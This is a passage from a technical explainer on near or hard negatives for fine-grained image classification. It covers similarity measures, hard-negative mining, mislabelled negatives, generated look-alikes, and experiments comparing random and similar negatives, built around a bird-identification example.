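which they then rescale to run from 0 to 1. The ten models agreed on broad neighbourhoods, such as birds with birds and weapons with weapons. They varied in how they ordered the closest neighbours, which is the order that matters for choosing near negatives.

Other embedding measures agreed less with the consensus. Bersch and colleagues fitted new classifiers on top of three networks trained without labels. The resulting class distances had rank correlations with the consensus of only 0.24 to 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also compared photographs directly, matching each one to the most similar photograph in the other class. That ranking correlated with the consensus at 0.43.

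The choice of distance measure can reverse a result. Bersch and colleagues pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes and recorded how often 35 models still recognised the object. When they ranked the backgrounds by the consensus distance, accuracy fell by 14.5 points from the nearest classes to the farthest. The drop was 10.2 points when they used a classifier fitted on DINOv2, a network trained without labels. With photograph-to-photograph distances from the same network, accuracy was about 2 points higher for the farthest classes than for the nearest. WordNet distance produced a U-shaped curve. A claim that negatives at a "medium distance" work best therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

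#### When photographs resemble each other and the classes do not

Embedding similarity reflects whatever two sets of photographs have in common, including their backgrounds. Filus and colleagues found that one network placed robins close to stages, perhaps because both often appear against the sky and some instruments look like branches. It also placed toucans close to green mambas, as both have green markings and similar surroundings. Another network placed coral reefs close to the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, although the two share only the category "object" in WordNet.

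The style of a picture can have the same effect. In Sun's first results, many extinct species formed a group of their own, possibly because their pictures were skeletons or paintings. Some recently split species also grouped together, perhaps because the network had seen too few photographs of them. Sun removed 249 extinct or recently split species before the later analyses.

Backgrounds influence how models classify photographs. When Bersch and colleagues erased the object from a photograph and filled the gap, six models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. In the lake example, an embedding of the whole photograph might therefore rank a floating log closer to the target than a plain-billed bird on a jetty. Cropping each photograph to the bird before computing the embedding removes most of the background, but differences in light and camera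 remain.

Class averages can also hide seasonal changes in appearance. Filus and colleagues describe a network that connected arctic foxes both to lions, whose coats resemble the foxes' brownish summer fur, and to white wolves, which look like the foxes in winter. Two bird species can likewise be hard to tell apart in one season and easy in another. It is therefore safer to build a graded set by scoring individual photographs than by giving each species a single grade.

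### A classifier's confusions

A more direct measure counts mistakes. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of photographs of class $i$ that a classifier labels as class $j$. Filus and colleagues average the two directions:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{C_{ij}+C_{ji}}{2}$$

If a classifier calls 12 of 100 marked birds plain-billed and 20 of 100 plain-billed birds marked, the similarity of the two types is 0.16, the average of the two error rates. The average doesn't show which error is more common, and a group searching for the marked bird would care more about the 20 false alarms.

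Confusions measure how hard classes are for a model to tell apart rather than how similar they look, so the grades change whenever the model does. They also do little to distinguish between dissimilar classes. A competent classifier mistakes neither a heron nor a kitchen for a grebe, so both score zero. Comparing probabilities, as Anderson and colleagues did, avoids this problem because probabilities differ even when the final answers are all correct.

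Kinship, embeddings and human error sometimes all mark the same pair of species as similar. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) scores how well a species' embeddings are separated from those of other species, and treats values below 0.70 as poor. The takahē and the Australasian swamphen, two birds of the same genus, scored about 0.58, and the wolf and the black-backed jackal about 0.63. Such pairs are also difficult for human annotators. More species were mixed up in infrared pictures, which have no colour, than in ordinary ones, so two species might be middle negatives by day and near negatives at night.

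### Human judgement

To measure similarity as people see it, one can show a person three photographs and ask which is the odd one out. The similarity of classes $i$ and $j$ is then

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\text{trials in which people leave } i \text{ and } j \text{ together}}{\text{all trials that contain both}}$$

The number of possible trios grows quickly with the number of species, from 120 for a shortlist of ten birds to 1,313,400 for 200. Who judges the similarity also matters. A newcomer may see two birds as identical, while an ornithologist looks first at the bill. The newcomer's judgment is more useful for choosing near negatives because it reflects overall appearance. The ornithologist's knowledge is needed later to check the labels.

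Replacing people with an embedding that correlates with their answers calls for caution. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compares how adults extend a word to new pictures with distances in image embeddings. The two were associated even for an untrained network with random weights, although the sizes of the correlations differed a great deal between networks. Some agreement with people therefore does not show that a network has learned to judge similarity. The pictures were also arranged so that visual and taxonomic distance tended to rise together, which makes their effects difficult to separate. Bersch and colleagues have not yet compared their consensus distance with human judgements.

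The four measures suit different stages of building the set. A taxonomy or an embedding can reduce thousands of classes to a shortlist, people can rank it by visual similarity, and the current model's confusions show which negatives it still gets wrong.

### Mining false alarms

The simplest way to build a set of near negatives is to let a partly trained classifier find them, a method called hard-negative mining:

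1. Train a classifier on the positives and an initial set of negatives, which can be random photographs.
2. Run it on a large pool of pictures that should not contain the target, and collect those it accepts. These are false alarms.
3. Add the false alarms to the negatives.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the pool yields few new ones.

This loop can also run within a single training session of a neural network. In *Fine-grained Categorization and Dataset Bootstrapping using Deep Metric Learning*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2016) trained a network with the triplet loss. Every 1,000 steps, they paused training to recompute the embeddings of all training images and select new triplets, keeping only those with a loss above zero. On their own dataset of 620 flower species, accuracy was 48.7% with random triplets and 64.6% with triplets selected this way. On CUB-200-2011, the figures were 61.2% and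 77.9%.

These gains are smaller than they look, because mining mostly made up for random triplets being too easy. An ordinary softmax classifier with no mining reached 65.1% and 77.2% on the same two datasets.

#### How mining collects mislabelled negatives

Mining selects pictures that the classifier finds similar to the target, and some of them do show the target. Suppose the group on the lake has 10,000 photographs that it believes contain no marked bird, but 100 do. A classifier that accepts 90% of photographs with marked birds and 5% of the rest would select 90 with a marked bird and 495 without one. Mislabelled photographs would then make up about 15% of the mined set, compared with 1% of the pool.

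The share of mislabelled negatives grows as the classifier improves. If retraining lowers the false-alarm rate to 1%, the next search of the same pool returns 90 marked birds and 99 real negatives, so nearly half of the images added as negatives are mislabelled.

Cui and colleagues avoided the very hardest triplets for this reason, as Schroff and colleagues had done with faces. Keeping every triplet with a loss above zero makes mislabelled photographs a smaller share of the triplets used, but someone has to look at the pictures to remove them.

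### People confirming candidates

Cui and colleagues also built such a check into their data collection:

1. They downloaded two million Instagram pictures tagged "flower" and used a general flower detector to discard about half.
2. A classifier assigned each remaining picture to one of the 620 species. They kept only the pictures for which its confidence was above 0.5.
3. People with botanical expertise saw each candidate beside example photographs and a description of the species. They answered one question: is this the species or not?
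4. Pictures with a "yes" joined the positives. Pictures with a "no" became hard negatives for that species.
5. Cui and colleagues retrained the classifier and moved on to the next batch of pictures.

Answering a yes-or-no question is much easier than choosing among 620 names. The labellers accepted 11,567 pictures and rejected 240,338, about 21 for every one accepted. If the researchers had treated every candidate as a negative, nearly 5% of their negatives would have been mislabelled.

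Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 73.7%. Of the 6.9 points gained, 3.4 came from the new positives and 3.5 from the hard negatives, which were pictures rejected during the search for positives. It took about twenty times as many negatives as positives to produce a similar gain.

Nobody recorded what the rejected pictures do show. A picture rejected from the lotus class could show a tulip, a species outside the dataset or no flower at all. The triplet loss can still use it as a negative for lotus, because that requires only that the picture not show a lotus. A softmax classifier, however, needs a class for every picture. If all rejected candidates go into one class called "other", a rejected lotus candidate that is really a tulip becomes a mislabelled negative for "tulip". This may partly explain why Cui and colleagues gained at most 1.9 points from the same hard negatives with a softmax classifier.

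Labellers also make mistakes. If they had wrongly rejected one true match in ten, about 1,300 positives would be among the 240,338 negatives, or roughly 0.5% of them. The group on the lake could estimate its own error rate by slipping photographs of known marked birds into the candidates and counting how many the labellers reject.

### Sampling from a taxonomy

A taxonomy can supply related negatives without a trained classifier. Sastry, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Global and Local Entailment Learning for Natural World Imagery*, trained a model to place photographs and taxonomic names in one shared space, with broad groups near a central point and species far from it. To find a negative for a name, they do the following:

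1. Go up from the name to its parent, for example from a species to its genus.
2. Pick a random sibling of the parent, which is another genus of the same family.
3. Pick a random child of that sibling.
4. Repeat the procedure separately at each rank.

The result is a cousin of the original name. A sibling would be a wrong negative because the loss trains the model to identify which names belong under a given parent, and a sibling has the same parent as the original.

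Compared with random negatives, the method raised accuracy from 62.22% to 65.09% on iNaturalist 2021 and from 59.12% to 62.64% on a set of 400 rare species. These accuracies are averages over all ranks down to species, so they do not show how much the method helped with the finest distinctions. The method also sampled names as negatives, rather than photographs.

The cousin rule can miss the most important look-alikes. The Common Tern and Forster's Tern share a genus, so the rule would never select one as a negative for the other at the species level. A photographic set should therefore start with siblings, such as these terns, and add cousins as the next grade.

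Here, mislabelled negatives come from the species names attached to the photographs. Contributors misidentify species, and taxonomists revise classifications. When a revision splits one species into two, older photographs keep the old name, so a photograph of the target species can be filed under the other species. For example, the takahē and the swamphen were once classified as a single species.

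Sun prepared 4.8 million bird photographs using two checks that take little effort. The first is to search for near-identical pictures and delete every copy of any that appears under more than one species, since at least one of its labels must be wrong. The second is to run a bird detector over the collection and review or delete the pictures in which it finds no bird. Neither check catches a clear bird photograph that has the wrong species label and appears only once. Sun also matched the family and order names to a single recent world list.

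### Generating look-alikes

When photographs of a look-alike are scarce, an image generator can produce more. D'Alessandro, Mahdavi-Amiri and Hamarneh (2026) needed such pictures for *RECOUNT*, a method for counting objects in crowded scenes. Existing counting programs locate objects well but often include look-alikes, such as jalapeños in a count of poblano peppers. RECOUNT adds a filter that accepts or rejects each located object.

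They trained the filter on a synthetic dataset, Synthalikes, which they built in three stages:

1. A language model merged the iNaturalist taxonomy with groups of manufactured and cultivated things, such as coins, fasteners and citrus varieties. The resulting tree has more than a thousand categories.
2. For each category, they collected real reference photographs from public collections and discarded unclear ones. An image generator then used the references, together with written scene descriptions, to produce crowded scenes containing only that category.
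3. They took each category's siblings in the tree as its near negatives. An existing counting program marked the position of the objects in every scene.

The negatives for each category were the other categories in its group plus two categories from other groups, so the set contained two grades of similarity. Training used a form of InfoNCE with a temperature of 0.07 and updated only a small network of about 1.2 million weights, on top of a large image network that stayed fixed.

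To count a new category, a user supplies one photograph of the target and one of each look-alike. The generator turns each photograph into a gallery of 12 scenes. RECOUNT accepts an object if its closest match across all the galleries is in the target's gallery.

On a benchmark called LOOKALIKES, the average counting error fell from 18.51 objects per image to 8.41, a reduction of 55%. On PairTally, it fell from 50.32 to 39.96, or 21%. Both comparisons are with the best earlier method that, like RECOUNT, needs neither marks on the test image nor retraining for each new category. FiGO, an earlier method that does retrain for each category, had already reached an error of 13.31 on LOOKALIKES, and compared with that the reduction is 37%. A further test, in which D'Alessandro and colleagues supplied the true positions of the objects, separates the contribution of the galleries from that of the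 training:

| Version of the filter | Target objects accepted | Look-alikes wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One real photograph per category, no training | 62.4% | 8.3% |
| Generated galleries, no training | 84.9% | 11.6% |
| Generated galleries and training on Synthalikes | 87.0% | 9.6% |

Most of the improvement in finding the target came from the galleries. Training with sibling negatives helped less, reducing wrongly accepted look-alikes by about a sixth. The headline reduction of 55% therefore doesn't measure what near negatives contribute.

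Another comparison supports cropping. The filter accepted 74.6% of target objects when it averaged features over a whole gallery scene, and 87.0% when it used only the features at the objects' positions.

#### Errors in generated negatives

A generator can fail to draw the intended category. RECOUNT's generator produced generic green peppers when given only the words "poblano peppers". When the generator had no reference photographs in either training or use, the filter accepted 72.7% of target objects instead of 87.0%. In the lake example, a generator might similarly draw a plain-billed bird with a stray dark spot on its bill, which would be a picture of the target labeled as a negative.

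Reference photographs reduce this risk, but they can be mislabelled. The only image filter that D'Alessandro and colleagues describe checks whether a reference clearly shows the broad category. A photograph of a Forster's Tern labelled "Common Tern" would pass because it clearly shows a tern, and every scene generated from it would repeat the error. Generated pictures can also contain artefacts that identify them as negatives.

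### Testing every negative

The most thorough automatic check comes from work on captions. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FineGen*, took 9,997 ImageNet pictures and produced one true description and ten false ones for each. The false descriptions serve as negatives for training models that match text to images. Changing a word does not always make a sentence false, however: a happy dog may also be a playful one. Kong and colleagues therefore test each candidate against the picture:

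1. One model changes attributes in the true description, such as a colour or a material, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.
2. A second model looks at the picture and checks two conditions. The new attribute must be absent from the picture, and the description must be plausible, which excludes a "furry car".
3. If either condition fails, the second model writes down the reason.
4. A third model uses that reason to correct the sentence, which then goes back to step 2.

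The grade depends on how many attributes are changed. Easy negatives may differ in several, while hard ones typically differ in only one. Of these methods, this one comes closest to Winston's near misses, because whoever makes the negative knows exactly what differs.

Human reviewers examined 11,423 descriptions and shorter phrases from the dataset and found 377 errors, or 3.3%. Each picture has ten negatives, so if the negatives have the same error rate and the errors are independent, about 28% of pictures have at least one faulty negative ($1-0.967^{10}$). The errors may not be independent, since Kong and colleagues warn that mistakes the checking model consistently misses end up in the dataset. They propose having different models check each other.

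CLIP is a widely used model that matches images with text. Training it on the dataset raised its accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark of fine attributes from 20.1% to 34.5%. On the easiest part, where the false descriptions are far from the truth, its accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 76.1%. The dataset cost about $100 to produce, or a cent per picture, so checking every negative is affordable even for a small project.

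The same test works for edited photographs. When a bird's mark has been painted out, the two conditions are that the mark is gone and that the picture still shows a believable bird.

### A specification for the lake

For the marked bird, a graded set could look like this:

| Grade | Contents | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Kitchens, cars, mountains, the empty lake | A general image dataset and the group's own cameras | A bird detector, then a person for every picture it flags |
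| Middle | Herons, ducks, cormorants and other birds of the lake | Named photographs from public collections | One current list of species names; no picture under two names |
| Near | Plain-billed birds, and any other species that people rank as close | The same lake, cameras and seasons as the positives | An expert confirms the species with the bill in view |
| Matched | Marked birds with the mark painted out | Copies of the group's own positives | A model, then a person, confirms that only the mark has changed |

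The group could build it in this order:

1. List every bird species recorded at the lake, whatever its family, so that a loon is not left out because it is a distant relative.
2. Crop all photographs to the bird and compute their embeddings with two different networks. Rank the negatives by their similarity to the positives, and examine by eye any that the two networks rank very differently.
3. Ask several people who do not know the birds to order the ten closest species using the odd-one-out test. Set the borders between the grades, and store each photograph's scores so that the borders can move later.
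4. Ask an expert to confirm every near negative. If the bill is hidden, set the photograph aside, because it could show either species.
5. Train a first classifier and mine the remaining photographs for false alarms. Two people who know the species check each one before it joins the negatives, and its grade depends on what it shows, not on the classifier's score.
6. Draw 300 random photographs from each grade and have an expert label them again without seeing the old labels. If none turns out to show a marked bird, the group can be about 95% confident that mislabelled negatives make up less than 1% of that grade.

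## How much do similar negatives improve fine-grained classification?

The group on the lake would spend most of its effort on near negatives, so it needs to know how much accuracy they add. To measure that, a researcher has to train two copies of one model that differ only in their negatives, then give both the same test. Few studies do this, because a new method usually introduces a new network, more images or a second model along with its negatives. The headline gain then reflects all of these changes. Only part of RECOUNT's headline gain, for example, came from training on look-alikes.

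### Random species or likely species

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) report one of the cleaner comparisons in *PCNN*. They wanted to improve a trained bird classifier without retraining it. The classifier, a ResNet-50, named the right species for 85.83% of the test photographs in CUB-200-2011, and the right species was among its ten highest-scoring species for 98.6% of them.

To choose among those ten, they trained a second network, called a comparator. It takes two photographs and returns the probability that both show the same species. The combined system then works as follows:

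1. The classifier gives every species a probability, and the system keeps the ten highest.
2. For each of the ten, the system finds the training photograph most similar to the new one.
3. The comparator scores the new photograph against each of these ten.
4. The system multiplies each species' original probability by the comparator's score and picks the highest product.

The comparator learns from pairs of photographs. A positive pair joins a photograph with a similar one of the same species. Nguyen and colleagues trained two versions of the comparator with different negative pairs. One version paired each photograph with similar ones from randomly chosen other species, and the other used similar ones from the wrong species that the classifier had ranked highest for that photograph, which tend to look like the correct species.

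| System | Accuracy on 200 species |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 85.83% |
| Classifier and comparator, negatives from random species | 86.55% |
| Classifier and comparator, negatives from likely species | 88.59% |

Adding a comparator raised accuracy by 0.72 points, and training it with better negatives than random species raised accuracy by another 2.04. The second gain amounts to about 118 of the 5,794 test photographs, or 15% of the errors that remained with random species. Nguyen and colleagues explain that pairs from random species look so different that the comparator learns mainly from the positive pairs. It then has little ability to spot the classifier's mistakes.

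The random species were still birds, so this experiment compares very similar negatives with moderately similar ones. Only about nine of the 199 wrong species were likely ones, so a random draw picks one of them less than 5% of the time. The experiment did not include unrelated images such as kitchens or cars, which would presumably have worked less well than random birds.

The test also favours the version trained on near negatives. The comparator is only given species from the classifier's top ten, and the other version was trained on few such pairs. Some of the 2.04 points may therefore come from matching the training pairs to the task. This gives the group on the lake a reason to collect negatives from the birds its classifier confuses.

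Unlike the three-detector classifier trained on near negatives alone, the comparator still rejected easy negatives after training on likely species, at least among birds. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it randomly matched bird photographs, it classified only 0.71% of the pairs as the same species. The reason may be that it started from the features of a network already trained to distinguish 200 species.

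Even with good negatives, most of the classifier's mistakes remained. For 12.8% of the photographs, the right species was in the top ten but not first. The comparator raised accuracy by 2.76 points, a little over a fifth of the gain possible from perfectly reordering the top ten.

The paper also reports much larger gains, but they do not isolate the effect of negatives. The same comparator raised a weak ResNet-18 from 60.22% to 83.60%. The comparator started from a network pretrained on iNaturalist, while the ResNet-18 was pretrained only on ImageNet, so the comparator added better bird features as well as better negatives. On dogs and cars, the full method improved the ResNet-50 classifiers by 0.49 and 1.33 points, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report results with random negatives for either.

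#### Look-alikes also help people

In a further experiment, 60 people without special knowledge of birds judged whether the system had correctly identified the species in a photograph. Some saw five examples of the species it had named, while the others saw one example of each of the five most likely species.

With examples of a single species, people caught 22% of the system's mistakes. With examples of five species the bird might be, and no more pictures in total, they caught 49%. They also wrongly rejected more of the correct answers, 20% instead of 9%. Their overall accuracy rose from 54.55% to 64.58% on a selection with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

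### Similar objects in a vision-language model

Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Same or Not?*, tried a similar swap on a model that answers questions in text. They built TWIN, a dataset of 561,000 questions about whether two photographs of household products show the same object. To find hard negatives, they used CLIP embeddings to shortlist similar objects, and people chose the final pairs, such as two white vases with slightly different shapes. They also used an image generator to make look-alikes with altered details, which people checked.

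The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model writes an explanation and an answer, and gets a reward only if the answer is right, so nobody has to write down what differs between the two vases.

The comparison used two copies of a model, each trained on 250,000 pairs. One copy got TWIN's hard negatives, and the other got random pairs of different objects. Both copies then answered 2,000 questions on each of six datasets. Half of the questions ask whether two pictures match, and half ask how many of three pictures match a reference, so guessing would score 37.5%.

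| Test images | No extra training | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, collected like TWIN | 50.1% | 51.1% | 65.3% |
| Shop products (ILIAS) | 43.5% | 53.1% | 58.4% |
| Landmarks | 53.9% | 57.9% | 54.9% |
| Works of art (MET) | 55.5% | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Birds (CUB) | 60.7% | 68.5% | 66.9% |
| Animals and plants (INQUIRE) | 54.4% | 60.9% | 68.7% |
| Mean | 53.0% | 58.6% | 63.1% |

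Practising with random pairs added 5.6 points on average, and hard negatives added another 4.5. The second average depends heavily on the top row, where the test pairs come from the same procedure as the hard training pairs. Without that row, hard negatives added 2.6 points.

The top row is also the most informative about near negatives. A model trained with random negatives, such as a fan paired with a mug, learned almost nothing that helped it tell two similar mugs apart. It scored 51.1%, one point above the untrained model. Training with hard negatives instead raised the score by 14.2 points.

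Random negatives did better than hard negatives by 1.6 points on birds and 3.0 points on landmarks. With 2,000 questions per dataset, chance alone can produce a difference of about 3 points between two equally good models, so the bird result could easily be noise and the landmark result is borderline. The training data contained neither birds nor landmarks, so its vases and mugs were not near negatives for any bird. Swapping hard negatives for random ones probably also changed the share of generated pictures, since some of TWIN's hard negatives came from an image generator.

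More data helped about as much as better negatives. Training on all 561,000 pairs instead of 250,000 raised the mean score from 63.1% to 67.0% and the bird score from 66.9% to 75.1%. GPT-4o, a much more capable general model of the time, scored 88.9% on the bird questions without any TWIN training.

### Phrases that fool the current model

The negatives for SAM 3, a model from Meta, are phrases rather than the photographs discussed so far. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) trained the model to take an image and a short phrase, such as "striped cat", and outline every object that matches. If nothing in the image matches, the phrase is a negative, and the model should return no outline.

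Their data engine, a loop of models and human annotators, looks for phrases that the current version of SAM 3 gets wrong:

1. It starts from a phrase that does describe something in the image, such as "gray Siamese cat".
2. It finds the phrase's place in a tree of 22.4 million concepts taken from Wikidata and collects relatives, such as "tabby cat", "Chihuahua" and "dog". A language model suggests further concepts that look similar.
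3. It runs SAM 3 on the image with each candidate phrase. If SAM 3 outlines nothing, the candidate is too easy, and the engine drops it.
4. If SAM 3 does outline something, the engine compares the outline with the known Siamese cat. When the two overlap enough, SAM 3 has mistaken the Siamese for a tabby, and "tabby cat" becomes a hard negative.
5. Another model, fine-tuned on human decisions, checks that the image really contains no tabby.

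The overlap test in step 4 guards against mislabelled negatives. An outline elsewhere in the picture might belong to a real tabby in the background, so the engine discards that phrase. Carion and colleagues retrained SAM 3 repeatedly on the growing dataset, and each new version changed which phrases counted as hard.

To measure the effect, they trained smaller versions of the model with different numbers of hard negatives per image. They scored two abilities separately. One is how well the model outlines objects that are present. The other is how well it decides whether the object is there at all, for which they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

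$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of present objects that the model finds and misses, respectively. $TN$ and $FP$ are the numbers of absent objects that it correctly rejects and wrongly reports as present. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

| Hard negatives per image | Quality of outlines | Presence (MCC) | Combined score |
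|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.4 | 0.44 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 62.9 | 0.62 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 62.4 | 0.67 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 62.8 | 0.68 | 43.0 |

The outlines hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement was in deciding whether the object was present, and the first five negatives per image produced three quarters of it. For example, if half of the phrases in a test name absent objects and a model finds 95% of the objects that are present, an MCC of 0.44 would mean that it wrongly finds about 57% of the absent ones, and 0.68 would mean about 29%.

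This is the largest effect in any of these experiments, but it doesn't isolate similarity. The version with 30 hard negatives also had more negatives, and Carion and colleagues did not train a version with 30 random phrases per image. Their benchmark also contains hard negatives, so again the training resembles the test. Many of the phrases are not fine-grained either. For example, a dog is at most a middle negative for a Siamese cat. SAM 3 still has difficulty with unfamiliar fine-grained concepts such as types of aircraft.

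#### Rejecting objects that are present

A model that has learned to reject look-alikes might also reject objects that do match. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, found that SAM 3 does this for some kinds of phrase. The median share of images with a detection was 99% in tests using ordinary category names, but 2% in tests using phrases about context, such as "camouflaged object", although every image contained a matching object.

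This happens because SAM 3 estimates once per image how likely the named object is to be present, then multiplies every detection's score by that estimate. A low estimate blocks all detections. In one set of camouflaged animals, SAM 3 had often located the animal, but a low estimate blocked the detection. When Wu and colleagues fixed the estimate at 1 and changed nothing else, the overlap between SAM 3's outlines and the true ones rose from 0.010 to 0.469, where 1 is a perfect match.

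Hard negatives are a plausible cause, because they train this estimate to be low, but the main text of the study does not make that connection. Some of its results point to unfamiliar wording. SAM 3 accepted "glass" on 93% of images of transparent objects, but "see-through object" on only 1%. It accepted the ordinary name of a camouflaged animal on 67% of images and "camouflaged animal" on 6%. Both phrases in each pair were tested on the same images, so resemblance between objects can't explain the difference.

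Wu and colleagues also trained a new presence estimate, using positives and checked negatives for the difficult phrases. Averaged over their tests, it accepted 98.8% of present concepts and rejected 84.7% of absent ones, compared with 35.9% and 99.6% for the original SAM 3. So negatives don't have to make a model overcautious if it also sees enough positives for the same phrases. Running these phrases on the versions of SAM 3 trained with 0 and 30 hard negatives would test whether negatives made it overcautious.

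### Look-alikes in the same prompt

A vision-language model can also compare several images within one prompt. He, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *C2FT*, used this to train models on groups of images that they confuse. After each pass through the training data, the method builds new groups:

1. It takes an image that the model labelled wrongly and looks for classes whose names are close in meaning to the wrong answer.
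2. It draws candidate images from those classes. For each candidate, it compares the probability that the model gives to the first image's label with the probability it gives to the candidate's own label. If the two differ by less than 0.20, the candidate becomes a hard negative.
3. It adds similar images of the correct class as positives.
4. It puts all the images into one prompt in random order and trains the model to label each of them.

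About 30% of the training data remains single images. Without the shuffling and the single images, the model tended to hedge by listing several similar answers, and accuracy on landmarks fell from 84.72% to 72.64%.

He et al. tested C2FT on aircraft, pets, cars, landmarks and two sets of questions about everyday scenes. Qwen3-VL-4B's average accuracy across all six was 57.65% before training, 79.08% after ordinary fine-tuning on single labelled images and 82.95% with C2FT. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. C2FT helped most on cars (85.72% to 93.27%) and aircraft (84.52% to 89.43%), and slightly reduced accuracy on pets.

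The extra 3.87 points combine the grouped prompts, the mined positives and the mined negatives. He and colleagues partly separated these by building groups at random, for two of the six tests:

| Training | Landmarks | Questions about scenes (GQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, single images | 82.31% | 65.74% |
| Groups chosen at random | 81.26% | 65.07% |
| Groups of confusing images | 84.72% | 70.16% |

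Random groups did slightly worse than no groups at all, so the benefit depended on which images the model saw together. But the random version replaced both the positives and the negatives, so the gains of 3.5 and 5.1 points reflect their combined effect.

Another result suggests that the look-alikes contributed. He and colleagues compared the gains over ordinary fine-tuning for a selection of landmark categories. Accuracy rose by 12.16 points for temples and 10.85 for canals, two categories whose embeddings overlapped heavily with those of others. It did not change for factories, whose embeddings were widely scattered.

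### Would the gains survive equal tuning?

Research on negatives has reported large gains. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many of the gains reported in metric learning, which trains embeddings with losses such as the triplet loss, shrank when they tuned every method equally.

A weak baseline can mislead in a similar way. In work by Cui and colleagues, training on mined triplets easily beat training on random ones but did only about as well as training an ordinary softmax classifier.

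The newer experiments avoid the crudest form of this problem, comparing a new method with old results from another laboratory, because each compares versions of one model on the same test. But none of the papers reports tuning the versions equally.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the random-species version of the comparator with the settings they had used for likely species. They had also chosen the number of likely species, ten, by accuracy on the test data. Raising it from five to ten had increased the comparator's accuracy on pairs from 92.94% to 94.44%, which shows how much such choices can matter. A similar search for random species might have recovered part of the 2.04-point difference. Chance variation between training runs is a less likely explanation, because three runs with likely species all ended between 88.42% and 88.82%.

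He et al. compared several cut-offs for step 2 of C2FT using the same landmark and GQA scores that they report as final results, so the reported gains may be inflated. With a cut-off of 0.10 instead of 0.20, landmark accuracy was 82.73%, only 0.4 points above ordinary fine-tuning. They do not report repeated runs, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

Tuning is unlikely to explain the result for new objects in TWIN, where the model trained on random pairs gained one point and the model trained on look-alikes gained fifteen. A different learning rate might narrow that gap, but training on pairs like a mug and a fan does little to teach a model the details that separate two mugs. The SAM 3 result is also too large to attribute to tuning alone, but it is unclear how much of it the same number of random phrases would have achieved.

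A better classifier may make the extra negatives less useful, as it did for Cui and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues added their comparator to NTS-Net, a network designed for fine-grained classification that reaches 87.04% on CUB-200-2011 by itself. Accuracy rose to 87.14%, or to 87.94% when the comparator alone ranked the ten species. A group that already has a strong bird classifier should therefore expect a smaller gain than the 2.76 points that the comparator added to the original ResNet-50. With that ResNet-50, the combined system also took about seven times as long per photograph as the classifier by itself.

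## Which degrees of similarity help most, and when is a negative too similar?

Most comparisons of negatives cover only two or three kinds, so they can show that similar negatives help, but not how similar a negative should be. In *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020) ranked all the negatives by hardness and trained networks on one slice of the ranking at a time.

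### One slice at a time

Cai and colleagues pretrained an image network on ImageNet using MoCo v2, which doesn't need labels. MoCo v2 makes two altered copies of each photograph and uses one as the anchor and the other as the positive. The negatives are altered copies of other photographs, drawn at random, and the loss is InfoNCE. After pretraining, they measured how accurately a simple classifier could name the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the network's features.

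One experiment ranked the negatives at each training step by cosine similarity to the anchor and kept only one slice of the ranking. Using only the hardest 5% lowered final accuracy by about 0.7 points compared with using all negatives. Using only the next 5% lowered it by 15 points, and using only the third 5% lowered it by 47. Each slice contained the same number of negatives, so the differences come from hardness.

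The reverse experiment, in which they removed a slice and kept the rest, tells more about moderately hard negatives:

| Negatives removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| Third-hardest 5% | 67.6% |
| Second-hardest 5% | 67.5% |
| Hardest 5% | 62.0% |
| Hardest 10% | 57.0% |
| Hardest 15% | 47.9% |

Removing only the second-hardest 5% of negatives did not reduce performance. Once the hardest 5% were gone, however, removing the second 5% lowered performance by another five points, and removing the third 5% lowered it by another nine. Moderately hard negatives can therefore partly replace harder ones. For example, if the group on the lake can't find enough plain-billed birds, ducks and herons become more useful.

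### The hardest 0.1%

The negatives at the very top of the ranking had a different effect. Cai and colleagues replaced the hardest 0.1% of negatives with the same number of others. They also used ImageNet's labels, which the network never saw in pretraining, to remove only images of the anchor's own class or only images of other classes.

| Negatives removed | Accuracy at temperature 0.07 | Accuracy at temperature 0.2 |
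|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| Hardest 0.1% | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| All images of the anchor's class | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| Hardest 0.1%, anchor's class only | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Hardest 0.1%, other classes only | 63.7% | 67.4% |

Images of the anchor's own class account for the whole gain. With 1,000 classes, about one random image in a thousand shows the same class as the anchor, and many of these images are at the top of the ranking. They are mislabelled as negatives, so the loss pushes two photographs of the same species apart, and the network can separate them only by superficial differences such as pose or background.

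The last row is the most relevant to look-alikes. When Cai and colleagues removed only the hardest images of *other* classes, accuracy fell by 1.1 points at the lower temperature and hardly changed at the higher one. The most confusing images therefore helped, or at worst did no harm, as long as they belonged to a different class.

### Limits of the ranking

The experiment covers one pretraining method, one dataset and one kind of test. Its percentages also depend on the pool of images. ImageNet has so many animal classes that, for a photograph of a bird, the hardest 5% of random negatives could all be animals. In a pool of only birds, many of the "easiest 95%" would be harder than those animals. The result therefore doesn't show that the group on the lake should throw away 95% of its negatives.

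Hardness here is also the network's own similarity score, which can differ from visual similarity. Cai and colleagues list the class pairs that the trained network placed closest together. Monarch butterflies and daisies come first, with an average similarity of 0.92, probably because people photograph monarchs on flowers. Airliners and wings are also on the list, at 0.79.

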